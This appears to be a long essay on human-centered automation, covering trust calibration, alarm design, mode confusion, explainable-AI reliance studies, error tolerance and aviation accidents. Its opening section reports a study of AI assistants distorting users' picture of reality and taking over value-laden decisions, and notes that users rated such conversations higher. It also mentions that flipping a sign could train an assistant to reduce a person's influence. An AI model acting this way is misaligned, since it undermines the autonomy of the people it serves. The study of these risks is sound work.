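People can also lose power to their own assistants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for cases in which the AI might distort a user's picture of reality, or in which users hand over moral judgments or actions that depend on their values. A user gives up very little by having an AI fill in a parking form, but may give up a great deal by sending a partner a breakup message exactly as the AI wrote it.

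Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though they were more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day could still have thousands of severe cases among them. The potential for disempowerment also increased over the study period, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of it. Those ratings fit Sheridan's warning about a false sense of empowerment, although people may also be especially grateful for help with painful personal matters.

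The study mostly measures potential harm because a transcript seldom shows what a user values. The clearest sign of actual harm is later regret, as when a user writes "I can't believe I listened to what you said". But many people who regret a decision will never tell the assistant, and others may have agreed with every word it wrote for them. The study also doesn't count people who gained control, such as a tenant who used an AI to understand a lease and challenge an unfair charge, so it can't show whether users gain or lose control overall. Researchers could test this by asking people what matters to them, giving an assistant to a randomly chosen half, and checking months later which group's decisions better matched their stated values.

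### Which outcomes, for whom and at whose cost

A designer who promises to empower people should state who will gain, which outcomes they will be able to change, and how much anyone else may lose. The designer should also measure results for the people who may lose as well as for the users. If the promise includes lasting ability or more say in the organization, the designer should test each separately.

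Systems that empower the operator also need a check on misuse. Myers and colleagues point out that reversing one sign in their method would train an assistant to reduce a person's influence, and someone could use such an assistant against political opponents. The people who gain from a system should therefore not be the only ones who can change its aims or see its records.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest monitoring real effect by comparing how often people get what they seek with how often they would get it by chance. Suppose each nurse has one weekend in four off. By chance, nurses would get the weekend they want 25 percent of the time. If they get it 30 percent of the time, the app has almost no effect, however many kinds of request it offers. The hospital could aim for 70 percent overall and at least 50 percent for every nurse over a year, including those without an AI assistant, while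 keeping every shift safely staffed. It could also collect requests for a week and settle clashes by lottery, so that fast assistants don't take everything. A committee with elected nurses could approve changes to the rules and decide which records managers may see.

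## Supporting trust and giving information

A nurse whose AI assistant requests shifts for her has to decide how often to check its requests. Two principles on Sheridan's list concern decisions like this one. The first is to support the operator's trust, and the second is to give the operator all the information he or she should want. They are related because designers often try to correct misplaced trust by giving people more information. Sheridan objected that too much trust and too little both cause serious problems, and that too much information overwhelms people.

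### Trust that matches the machine

In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust in automation as the attitude that the automation will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do.

Trust has to match reliability for each kind of case, not just on average. Suppose software interprets 99 percent of sharp X-rays correctly but only 54 percent of blurred ones, and a fifth of X-rays are blurred. Overall, it is right 90 percent of the time. A doctor who has 90 percent confidence in every result is right about the average but far too trusting when the image is blurred. Lee and See used the term "resolution" for how closely trust follows such differences in reliability.

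Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't trust. They define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A questionnaire about trust can miss both because it measures the attitude and not the behavior.

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described similar failures for automation in general. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting automation that would help. The 1995 grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is an example of misuse. Soon after the ship left Bermuda, the antenna cable of its satellite navigation unit came loose, and the unit began estimating the position from speed and heading. The officers followed the unit for more than a day, and the ship ran aground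 off Nantucket, about 17 miles off course.

In 1987, Conrail locomotives ran past a stop signal at Chase, Maryland, into the path of a passenger train, and 16 people died. Someone had muted a warning whistle in the cab with tape, which is an example of disuse. The crew had also smoked marijuana, so even an unmuted whistle might not have prevented the crash.

The FAA's 2003 design standard warns that higher trust is not always better, because people may overlook the automation's errors. It adds that trust is harder to regain after a failure than to build initially. To increase trust, it recommends making automation reliable, predictable, robust and useful, and using terms and procedures that people already know. Reliability gives people a good reason to trust a machine, but familiar terms could also make an unreliable machine seem trustworthy.

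### When most alarms are false

Distrust of a good alarm can be reasonable. Suppose a machine has a fault in 1 of every 1,000 checks. Its alarm detects 99 percent of faults, and also goes off in 1 percent of the checks where nothing is wrong. In a million checks:

- there are 1,000 faults, and the alarm goes off for 990 of them
- there are 999,000 checks without a fault, and the alarm goes off in 9,990 of them
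- only 990 of the 10,980 alarms, or 9 percent, are real.

The manufacturer can truthfully advertise that the alarm detects 99 percent of faults, even though 91 percent of its alarms are false. An operator who assumes that every alarm is false will therefore usually be right.

Ignoring the alarm may still be a mistake. An alarm raises the probability of a fault from 0.1 percent to 9 percent, so operators have to investigate about 11 alarms to find one fault. At ten minutes each, that takes almost two hours, which is well worth it in a nuclear plant but not for an office printer. An operator with calibrated trust knows how likely an alarm is to be real, but whether to respond also depends on how serious a missed fault would be. The operator can trust this alarm much more when it is silent, since only 10 of the 989,020 checks without an alarm involve a fault.

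Many alarms go off when a reading crosses a threshold. A designer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the alarm will then miss faults that produce weaker readings. The table shows the effect over a million checks, assuming the readings with and without a fault follow bell curves of equal width.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Faults detected | Faults missed | Share of alarms that are real |
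|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 990 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 941 | 59 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 825 | 175 | 89% |

The highest threshold misses more than 17 times as many faults as the lowest, but operators might still find more faults with it. If they investigate half of the alarms when most are false, and all of them when most are real, they will find 825 faults with the highest threshold and 495 with the lowest.

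Better equipment can reduce false alarms while adding fewer missed faults. If the designer installs two independent sensors of the original kind and requires both to detect a fault, there will be about 100 false alarms and only 20 missed faults. But the sensors may not be independent, since ice that blocks one probe on an aircraft can block the others too.

### The alarms at Three Mile Island

Even real alarms can be useless if too many go off at once. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor system. According to the presidential commission that investigated, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than two hours behind. Nobody blocked the leak for more than two hours,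 and about half of the reactor core melted.

The operators had too little information as well as too much. A light on the control panel showed whether the valve had received a command to close, not whether it had closed, so they assumed it was shut when the light went out. The pressure in the tank that collected the escaping water strongly suggested that the valve was still open, but that gauge was behind the main panel. Silencing 90 alarms would have made the control room calmer, but it would not have shown the operators whether the valve was open.

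An operator who takes three seconds to read each alarm needs five minutes to read 100 of them, not counting time to think about what they mean. EEMUA, a British association of industrial companies, advises that up to about 10 alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset are manageable and more than 100 are clearly excessive. A limit like this is easy to check, but a designer could meet it by removing the wrong alarms.

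### Asiana 214 and mode confusion

A single item of information can also go unnoticed. On 6 July 2013, Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, was too high on its approach to San Francisco. According to the accident report, which Sheridan quotes, the pilot selected an autopilot mode to descend faster. But the aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so it began to climb.

The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which had been controlling the aircraft's speed, to HOLD mode, in which it does not control speed. The display showed the new mode, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. The aircraft slowed to about 103 knots instead of the planned 137 and struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

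The report blamed the crew's expectations, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Sheridan accepted that more training was one answer, but also asked whether the automation had become too complex for busy pilots to understand when they needed to. The label "HOLD" was probably unhelpful too, since a pilot could easily take it to mean that the autothrottle was holding the speed.

Mode confusion means believing that the automation is in one mode when it is in another. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on simulator studies, surveys and incident reports to explain how it arises. They found that the risk is greatest when three conditions coincide:

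1. The automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand.
2. The crew has gaps in its understanding of how the automation works.
3. The automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Crews usually discovered the misunderstanding from the aircraft's unexpected behavior, such as flying through the altitude where it should have leveled off, rather than from the displays. By then there may be too little time to recover. Woods and Sarter paraphrase one pilot's complaint as "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in". In a later study, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eye movements of 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots often failed to verify the modes they had selected or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself.

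The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) covered aircraft from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker, and its investigators heard concerns about mode awareness on every type. They also found that highly automated airliners generally had a better safety record than the previous generation, so mode confusion was a reason to improve the automation rather than remove it.

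More information on the screen might not have helped the Asiana crew, because the crucial word was already there. Woods and Sarter warn that after an accident, people often ask why nobody put the available data together. That question is easier to ask once you know which of the hundreds of readings mattered.

Rules about information can also conflict. The FAA's 2003 standard requires automation to keep people informed of its operating mode, but also advises against interruptions at busy moments. For example, it suggests preventing some functions from interrupting pilots during takeoff and landing. A designer who applied that advice to mode changes would have suppressed notice of the mode change that mattered on Asiana 214. The better test is whether the pilot must act on the information before the busy period ends.

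### Whether explanations improve reliance on AI

An explanation of an AI system's advice may seem a better guide than a warning light because it gives people something to check. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments from 27 articles in which people classified cases with or without such help.

| People with AI advice and explanations, compared with people who had | Participants | Difference in performance, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
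|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4,589 | +0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice without explanations | 7,706 | +0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Most of the benefit therefore came from the advice. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore one without them only about 52.5 percent of the time. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but 0.05 in those with a low risk, which could be due to chance. Haag found no clear difference between explanations that highlight important features, show similar cases, or describe what would have changed the result.

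Reviews that do not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice can give a more favorable impression of explanations. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance. In one study, accuracy rose from 82.5 to 88.5 percent, but the doctors had received AI assistance as well as explanations. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments, which is an improvement only if the doctors had trusted the AI too little before.

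A small average effect can hide larger effects that cancel out. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI.

| What came with the AI's answer | Agreement when the AI was right | Agreement when the AI was wrong |
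|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what a designer should want. When people saw only the answer, they agreed more often with wrong answers than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

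The best design depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment, people given only links answered 52.6 percent of the questions correctly overall, and those given only explanations answered 47.7 percent correctly. If the AI had been right 90 percent of the time and people had agreed with it at the same rates, those given only explanations would have answered 72.1 percent correctly and those given only links 69.2 percent. The two designs would do equally well if the AI were right about 75 percent of the time.

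But people who accepted every answer from the 90 percent AI would have been right 90 percent of the time. With an AI that good, people in this experiment would have lost more by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones. Kim and colleagues used answers from 2024, and AI has improved greatly since then, so designers should not assume that over-reliance is always the larger problem. People who knew that the AI was usually right might also have agreed with it more often.

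Information that merely looks like evidence can increase reliance too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that used photographs and technical specifications. Some people saw what the AI had concluded from each. People followed the AI's overall advice more often when the two conclusions agreed, but conflicting conclusions did not change their decisions.

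Agreement did not indicate accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers set the AI to be right 75 percent of the time whether or not there was agreement. In many real systems it probably would, so the participants' habit of trusting agreement may be sensible there. Their failure to respond to a visible conflict is more worrying, since designers often hope that showing conflicts will make people look more closely.

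### When an explanation is worth checking

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that results differed greatly between tasks. In one experiment, 27 people tried to work out the missing picture in visual pattern puzzles. They were right 37.0 percent of the time alone and 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer. Seeing an explanation as well made them more confident but no more accurate, at 48.8 percent.

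The result was the opposite for logic questions from the American law school admission test. People were right 48.5 percent of the time when they saw only the AI's answer, but 72.5 percent when they also saw an AI-written explanation. The AI was right on 60 percent of the questions, so people who saw explanations did better than they would have by accepting every answer. They corrected 47.5 percent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5 percent for people who saw only the answer.

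A likely reason is that people can check a written argument against the question line by line, whereas checking an explanation of a visual puzzle may require solving the puzzle again. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five experiments with 731 people that support this account: explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. However, Cohen and colleagues had only 20 people in each group for the logic questions. They also used a different AI model for those questions than for the puzzles, so better explanations could account for part of the difference.

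The effect of an explanation depends on the person as well as the task. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of individual predictions reduced over-reliance among people who do not particularly enjoy effortful thinking, but increased it among those who do. A designer who tests an explanation only on colleagues who enjoy such thinking could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about its effect on other users.

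### Designs that helped people catch errors

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people accepted an AI's advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Explanations that showed examples or important features generally had no effect. A second opinion helped, and so did cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept the advice. One version requires people to record their own answer before they see the AI's.

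*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective versions of cognitive forcing frustrating or cumbersome. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people did best on the AI's wrong predictions when using the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses a design by asking customers which they prefer could therefore pick the one that lets the most errors through.

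Cognitive forcing also doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* reports that three kinds of it failed to reduce the AI's influence when 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. This may be because making people think does little good if they have no independent way to judge the case.

Giving people the underlying evidence can provide that independent check. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They could open the documents behind the verdict with one click in the same window. People rated this evidence the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong, but used it less when they also had a written explanation.

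In a small pilot, some people concentrated so much on the documents that they ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the task and added a five-minute limit to make people pay attention to the AI. That change was sensible for a study of AI advice, but the pilot suggests that people with good evidence and enough time may not need the advice.

How easily people can reach the evidence may matter too. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the sources were on outside websites, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a source were right 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent when people left the links unopened. Those who opened a source may have been more careful to begin with, but a designer can still make checking easier by showing the relevant paragraph beside the answer.

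People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to do this. In one case, the answer was "yes" to whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but the explanation's figures put the share at about half. People agreed with 69.7 percent of these answers, compared with 83.3 percent when the explanation was consistent. Software that removes contradictions from an explanation without correcting the answer would therefore make errors harder to catch.

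Evidence is mixed on whether showing the AI's uncertainty helps. Raees and Papangelis list it among the methods with no effect, and Cohen and colleagues found no significant gain from showing probabilities. But in *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing how certain the AI was and having it ask people questions both improved their reliance. A confidence figure can help only if it is accurate. If the X-ray software gave 90 percent confidence for every image, displaying the figure would mislead doctors about the blurred ones.

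### What to tell people, and when

Withholding information from operators is also a hazard, as Boeing showed when it left MCAS out of the 737 MAX manuals. Pilots may urgently need a fact on an unusual flight even if they have never needed it before. Leaving something out of a manual can still seem helpful to designers when training time is short. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that manufacturers were building systems that took longer to learn than the time available for training.

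The choice is easier if the designer asks what decision each piece of information affects and how soon the operator will have to make it. For an autothrottle, the answer might look like this:

| When the pilot needs it | Information | Where to put it |
|---|---|---|
| Within seconds | The autothrottle has stopped controlling speed | A signal that pilots notice without looking for it |
| Within minutes | Why it stopped and how to restart it | A display that pilots can open with one action |
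| Before the flight | Which actions cause it to stop | The manual and simulator training |

The same fact can belong in more than one place. The FAA's 1996 report recommended that manuals explain when an autopilot or autothrottle will engage, disengage or change to another mode. This information would help pilots understand a signal in flight, but they could not look it up during the last 30 seconds of an approach.

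The principle of giving information is usable when it specifies the decision, who makes it and how much time they have, and when someone has tested whether people notice and understand the information in that time. The principle of supporting trust is usable when people rely on the automation as much as its measured reliability in the kind of case they face justifies. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* cites an argument that thorough testing of an AI model achieves the aims of explanations more directly than explanations do. Testing can show how much trust a model deserves, but doctors still need to learn the results and apply them to the patient they are treating.

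A hospital could tell its doctors that the X-ray software is right on 99 percent of sharp images and 54 percent of blurred ones, then test them on recorded cases with known answers. The hospital might require them to accept at least 95 percent of the software's correct results on sharp images and reject at least 70 percent of its wrong results on blurred ones. If they accepted too many wrong results, the software could hide its answer for blurred images until the doctor had recorded their own. If 20 of every 100 X-rays were blurred and each took two extra minutes, this would add 40 minutes, compared with 200 minutes if the software hid its answer for all 100.

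An aircraft manufacturer could test its mode display by having the autothrottle stop controlling speed during simulated approaches, without warning the crews. The manufacturer could pass the display only if nearly all crews noticed the change before the speed fell 5 knots below the target. If too many crews missed it, the manufacturer could add a spoken alert and repeat the test. It could also count how often the alert sounded unnecessarily on normal approaches.

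## Reducing human error and variation

When a spoken alert prompts every crew to restore thrust, fewer crews miss the mode change, and crews differ less in how they react. Sheridan combines these aims in his list as the principle of minimizing human error and variation in response.

An error is a departure from what someone intended or what the task required. Variation is any difference in how people act, harmful or not. Either can occur without the other. Two pilots can land safely using different techniques, and every nurse in a hospital can make the same error by following an incorrect dosing table.

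Some engineers have valued uniformity for its own sake. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) lists advantages that Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry saw in automation in 1980, including relief from small errors and "damping of individual differences". But uniformity can spread a mistake. Suppose 100 hospitals each write their own dosing table, and each table has a 1 percent chance of containing a dangerous mistake. On average, one hospital will have a bad table, and its doctors may notice that it differs from their neighbors'. If all 100 share one table with the same 1 percent chance, the average is still one hospital with a bad table, but any mistake affects all of them, and no doctor has a different table to compare it with. Sharing may still be better, because the hospitals could pool their checking and perhaps cut the chance to 0.1 percent.

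Automation concentrates errors in a similar way. The Aerospace Corporation cites James Reason's argument that automation only moves human error from the operator to designers, maintenance staff and supervisors.

### Preventing errors and catching them

Billings wrote that human errors contribute to roughly two thirds of airline accidents, and he described two defenses. An error-resistant system makes errors hard to commit, for instance through simple controls and clear displays. An error-tolerant system catches errors or limits their effects. For example, a flight computer could flag a western longitude that a pilot has entered between two eastern ones.

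Billings wanted systems both to prevent errors and to catch those that still occur, because people make some errors seemingly at random and designers can't foresee them all. Suppose pilots make 2,000 errors in a million entries. Better controls that prevent half would alone leave 1,000, and a check that catches 90 percent would alone leave 200. Using both would leave 100.

The two defenses differ in how they treat an action that is usually wrong but occasionally right. Letting the air out of the cabin in flight is probably a mistake, but it can also clear smoke. A control that refuses the command prevents the mistake but also stops the crew from clearing smoke this way. A request for confirmation catches many mistakes and still lets the crew go ahead. Closing the fuel valves on both engines of a twin-engine aircraft in flight is another such action. Billings considered it almost certainly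 an error, but on some airliners it is the first step in the drill for restarting two failed engines.

### Ground-proximity warnings

Ground-proximity warnings provide some of the best evidence for the principle. *Aviation Safety*, from the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, reports that crashes of controllable aircraft into terrain account for 3 percent of accidents but nearly a quarter of deaths.

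American regulators required the device in 1974, according to Honeywell's *Don Bateman's Brainchild Still Saving Lives After 50 Years*. Early versions measured the height above the ground directly below, so they could give little warning of a steep mountain ahead. An enhanced version from the 1990s compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain.

An Airbus analysis reported by Flight Safety Foundation found that the rate of these crashes fell by a factor of seven between 1997 and 2017. Even so, the International Air Transport Association counted 42 fatal ones from 2008 to 2017, with 892 deaths. The fall was not due to the warnings alone, because cockpit displays also made navigation more accurate over the same period.

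Comparing regions gives a little evidence of the device's effect. FlightGlobal's *North America and western Europe's accidents fall* reports that accident levels stagnated in the rest of the world. Don Bateman, the Honeywell engineer who invented the device, attributed part of the difference to those two regions making it compulsory. But they probably also had better radar coverage and training. Bateman also told FlightGlobal of more than 30 incidents in which the enhanced device had given crews timely warning. Some of those crews might have noticed the danger anyway, and Bateman's employer sold the equipment. But even if only a third of them would otherwise have crashed, the device saved about ten aircraft.

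A warning works only if the pilots respond, and they seldom have time to investigate first. Bateman (2015) wrote that data from the devices showed most pilots recovering after an alert. A working group at NBAA, an American business aviation association, found that response rates were "generally quite poor". Both findings may be true, because the working group was concerned with prompt responses and a pilot can recover after a dangerous delay.

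NBAA's group also found that response rates hardly depended on visibility, time of day or terrain. A pilot with a clear daytime view of flat ground may have good reason to disregard a warning, but a pilot in cloud near mountains almost never does. If pilots were disregarding warnings out of good judgment, we would expect them to respond more often in cloud. The variation therefore looks like inconsistency rather than judgment, and an airline would lose little by using training to remove it.

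### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Sheridan objected that a good system tolerates some error. The Aerospace Corporation's version of his objection wrongly credits Darwin with the idea of "requisite variety". The concept comes from Ross Ashby, as Dubberly Design Office notes. Ashby was a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

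Ashby's law holds that a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances that call for different ones. Suppose a greenhouse can become too cold, too hot or too dry, but the rules allow its operator only to heat or cool it:

| Disturbance | Heat | Cool |
|---|---|---|
| Too cold | Corrected | Worse |
| Too hot | Worse | Corrected |
| Too dry | Not corrected | Not corrected |

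Even a skilled operator cannot protect the plants in a drought without permission to water them, and adding five more heater settings would not help.

The law also has a numerical form. If no single response gives the same result for two different disturbances, as in this table, then *D* disturbances and *R* responses produce at least *D*/*R* different results. Here *D*/*R* is 3/2, so there are at least two results, and only one of them can be "corrected".

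This supports giving each operator a range of responses, but not having ten operators react to the same cold night in ten different ways. The operator must also recognize the disturbance, because an operator who chose at random among heating, cooling and watering would be right only a third of the time.

Darwin used "variation" differently, to mean the differences between individuals. Most of these are useless or harmful, and selection preserves the few that help. A company can find better working methods in much the same way, but it should run the trials in a simulator if a failure could kill someone.

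Automatic systems can lack requisite variety too. Gawron describes a DC-9 that crashed at Charlotte, North Carolina, in July 1994 after meeting severe wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) near the ground. The designers had included a wind-shear warning, but the system suppressed it while the wing flaps were moving. Because the flaps were moving at the time, a crew permitted only to follow the warning would have received no signal to act.

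### United 232

On July 19, 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart at 37,000 feet, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems. The pilots could no longer move the surfaces that steer the aircraft. Nobody had prepared a response to this disturbance because, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), the manufacturer, the regulator and the airline had considered it too unlikely to need a procedure.

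The aircraft was already in a descending right turn when the captain reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings began to level. The crew then steered with the two remaining engines. An off-duty instructor traveling as a passenger worked the throttles, one in each hand. The nose rose and fell about once a minute, and the crew had to correct this while using unequal thrust to keep the wings level.

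They reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the engine failed. The aircraft was flying at about 215 knots and descending at 1,620 feet a minute when its right wing struck the ground and it broke up. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died and 184 survived.

Investigators later asked other DC-10 pilots to attempt the landing in a simulator. The pilots could control speed, direction, touchdown point or rate of descent separately, but controlling them all at once was virtually impossible. Ashby's law suggests this was partly because they had only two throttles in place of a full set of controls. The NTSB concluded that nobody could have landed the aircraft safely on a runway, and that training for this emergency would not have helped.

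### What one rescue can show

The crew almost certainly saved lives by improvising, but no procedure existed for them to break. The case therefore supports letting people act when no procedure fits, but it provides little evidence about when they should ignore a procedure that does fit.

Uniform training also contributed to the rescue. The NTSB thought the pilots' teamwork showed the value of cockpit resource management, which is training in how to share information and use everyone's help. United had run this training for a decade. A captain without that habit might not have brought the instructor up from the passenger cabin to help.

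The accident also began with an error that more uniform work might have prevented. United's staff inspected the failed engine part 760 flights before the accident and missed a crack about half an inch long. The NTSB named inadequate attention to human limitations in these inspections as the probable cause. The accident therefore supports both more consistent inspections and more freedom in the cockpit.

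Famous rescues are also a biased sample, because people celebrate successful improvisations, while investigators are likely to classify harmful ones as pilot error. The copilot of Air France 447, for example, did something unusual when he pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled.

Suppose crews depart from procedure 1,000 times, and that this saves the aircraft in 5 cases, destroys it in 15 and makes no difference in 980. The 5 would appear in a book of heroic flights and the 15 in accident files. A researcher with all 1,000 records could compare the two numbers, but would first have to work out what would have happened in each case if the crew had followed the procedure, which is hard even for a single flight.

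### The ironies of human factors

A more general defense of variation does not depend on rescues. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, borrow Bainbridge's sense of an irony as a solution that makes the problem bigger. They argue that the usual methods for controlling human variability all depend on it:

| Method | How it limits variation | Why it still needs variation |
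|---|---|---|
| Training | It teaches people the required actions | Some situations are not in the course |
| Procedures | They prescribe one correct way to work | No script covers every situation, and breaking a rule is sometimes safer |
| Design | It fits equipment to the work as designers imagine it | Users have to bridge the gap between imagined and actual work |
| Automation | It accepts only the inputs its designers defined | Users have to interpret its output and fit their intentions to those inputs |

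One of their examples comes from Richard Cook and David Woods's study of heart operations. New monitoring equipment did not suit the work, so the staff went through an elaborate setup before each operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. If they had used the equipment as it arrived, they could not have monitored the patient properly.

Hollnagel and Dekker conclude that variability is "an indispensable asset". They also make the stronger claim that constraining people through training or design increases their variability, but their paper is theoretical and offers no measurements to support this.

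The best reply is that work can need some variation without needing all of it. A pilot's freedom to ignore a terrain warning in cloud does not make up for a flaw in the design. Even the operating-room example partly supports reducing variation. Variation helped the staff find a setup that worked, but they then repeated it each time and came to call the result the "normal" screen. Equipment that started up with that screen would have spared them the repeated setup.

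Uniformity has also worked well in aviation. Billings thought the success of air transport showed how far people can learn to behave uniformly, though he warned that uniformity raises training costs and may reduce initiative.

Hollnagel and Dekker themselves accept that variability should stay "within acceptable limits". They would do this by understanding how people actually work instead of enforcing compliance, but they do not explain how to set the limits. They usefully suggest asking workers what obstacles management puts in their way and what is the stupidest thing it asks them to do. A manager who only punishes departures from procedure will probably hear about fewer of them, and may never learn when a procedure is wrong.

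### Where to allow variation

The limits should depend on whether designers know the disturbance and whether anyone can undo an error:

| | Error can be undone | Error cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Known disturbance | Suggest a standard method, but let people change it | Require one tested response |
| Unknown disturbance | Let people experiment | Let people improvise, with a second person checking if time allows |

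A terrain warning in cloud belongs in the top right of the table, and United 232 in the bottom right. Operators should be allowed to improvise in cases like United 232, because the alternative may be to do nothing, but they should try reversible steps first. The captain's reduction of thrust was reversible, since he could have restored it if the roll had become worse.

People need to know before an emergency which rule applies. An airline could require pilots to climb at every terrain warning unless it is daylight and they can already see that the path ahead is clear. Pilots would then use their own judgment only when they have good information.

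The two kinds of situation also need different tests. For the terrain warning, an airline could require 98 of 100 crews to start the climb within three seconds in a simulator, and treat differences between crews as a fault in the training. For failures that no manual covers, it should judge crews by whether they keep the aircraft under control, even if their methods differ.

Drills and improvisation are sometimes not enough, as the simulator trials after United 232 showed. The remedy then is to remove the disturbance. The DC-10's manufacturer added a shutoff valve to one of the hydraulic systems so that similar tail damage would leave the pilots with some working controls.

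## Finding the best combination for stated goals

A valve like that adds cost and a little weight to every aircraft, and hardly any aircraft will ever need it. Whether to install it depends on how much a little more safety is worth. The last meaning on Sheridan's list bases the whole design on such judgments. It defines human-centered automation as the best combination of human and automatic control, where explicit objectives define "best". The objection in The Aerospace Corporation's version is "Don't we wish we always had explicit system objectives!"

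An objective is explicit if two strangers could apply it to the same set of options and choose the same design. It has to specify what to measure, for whom and over what period. It also has to specify how much of one result is worth giving up for another, which most lists of goals leave out.

Billings's definition has the same gap. It refers to "stated objectives", a phrase he kept in a later book. His objectives for air transport were safety, reliability, economy and comfort. He accepted that these conflict but did not specify how to trade one for another.

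American law was no more precise. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 required "the highest level of public safety". Billings pointed out that, taken literally, this means taking any step that may improve safety, whatever it costs. The industry had come closer to taking any step proven to improve safety. Under that reading, the manufacturer could wait until the Sioux City accident proved that the DC-10 needed its valve, which the literal reading would have required from the start.

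### Whether this principle replaces the other nine

The usable versions of the other principles all refer to results, such as how many growths doctors find or how many crews notice a mode change in time. One could conclude that the list has only one real principle, to choose whatever works best, and nine rules of thumb for doing so.

There is a good argument for this. If giving operators the final say makes things worse on every listed goal, then either there is no reason to keep the rule, or the reason, such as a defendant's right to a hearing before a judge, is a goal missing from the list.

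The argument succeeds partly because anything can count as a goal. A designer can make the principles consistent by adding "the operator keeps the final say" to the list of goals, but that doesn't establish whether operators should have the final say, and people will now disagree about the goals instead.

The rules of thumb also remain useful as a starting point for the designer of a new system, who has no results yet. They help designers decide what to measure, too. A hospital that had never considered misplaced trust might record how accurate its doctors are with AI advice, but not how often they accept the AI's mistakes.

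### Whether anything human-centered remains

A port's automated cranes might move more containers than human crews did and injure nobody. For throughput and safety, the best combination of human and automatic control would then be full automation. Billings would not call this human-centered, but the tenth principle gives no reason to object unless the port has other goals.

One answer is to include human interests among the goals. Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry, whose list Billings adapted, included a pleasant, safe and healthful working environment for the crew. *Appropriate Automation Integrating Technical, Human, Organizational, Economic and Cultural Factors* (Martin, Kivinen and colleagues, 1991) lists goals at several levels, from the accuracy of the equipment to job satisfaction, national employment and the preservation of nature.

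A goal about working conditions protects workers less than it seems to, because a port could meet it perfectly by dismissing all its crane crews. The port would also have to consider what happens to the people it dismisses, for instance by checking what its former crane operators earn two years later. Even then, removing workers may be the best way to meet the goal. Few people would keep a worker beside a leaking chemical tank if a robot could do the job. Including human interests therefore protects people's welfare, but not necessarily their role in the system.

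A stricter approach is to reserve some functions for people before comparing any designs. The Usability Body of Knowledge, a reference work for designers, recommends this where there are ethical constraints, technical limitations or safety considerations. A court could keep sentencing with judges, for example, however well software performed. But someone has to justify reserving each function, or the restriction will merely protect existing jobs.

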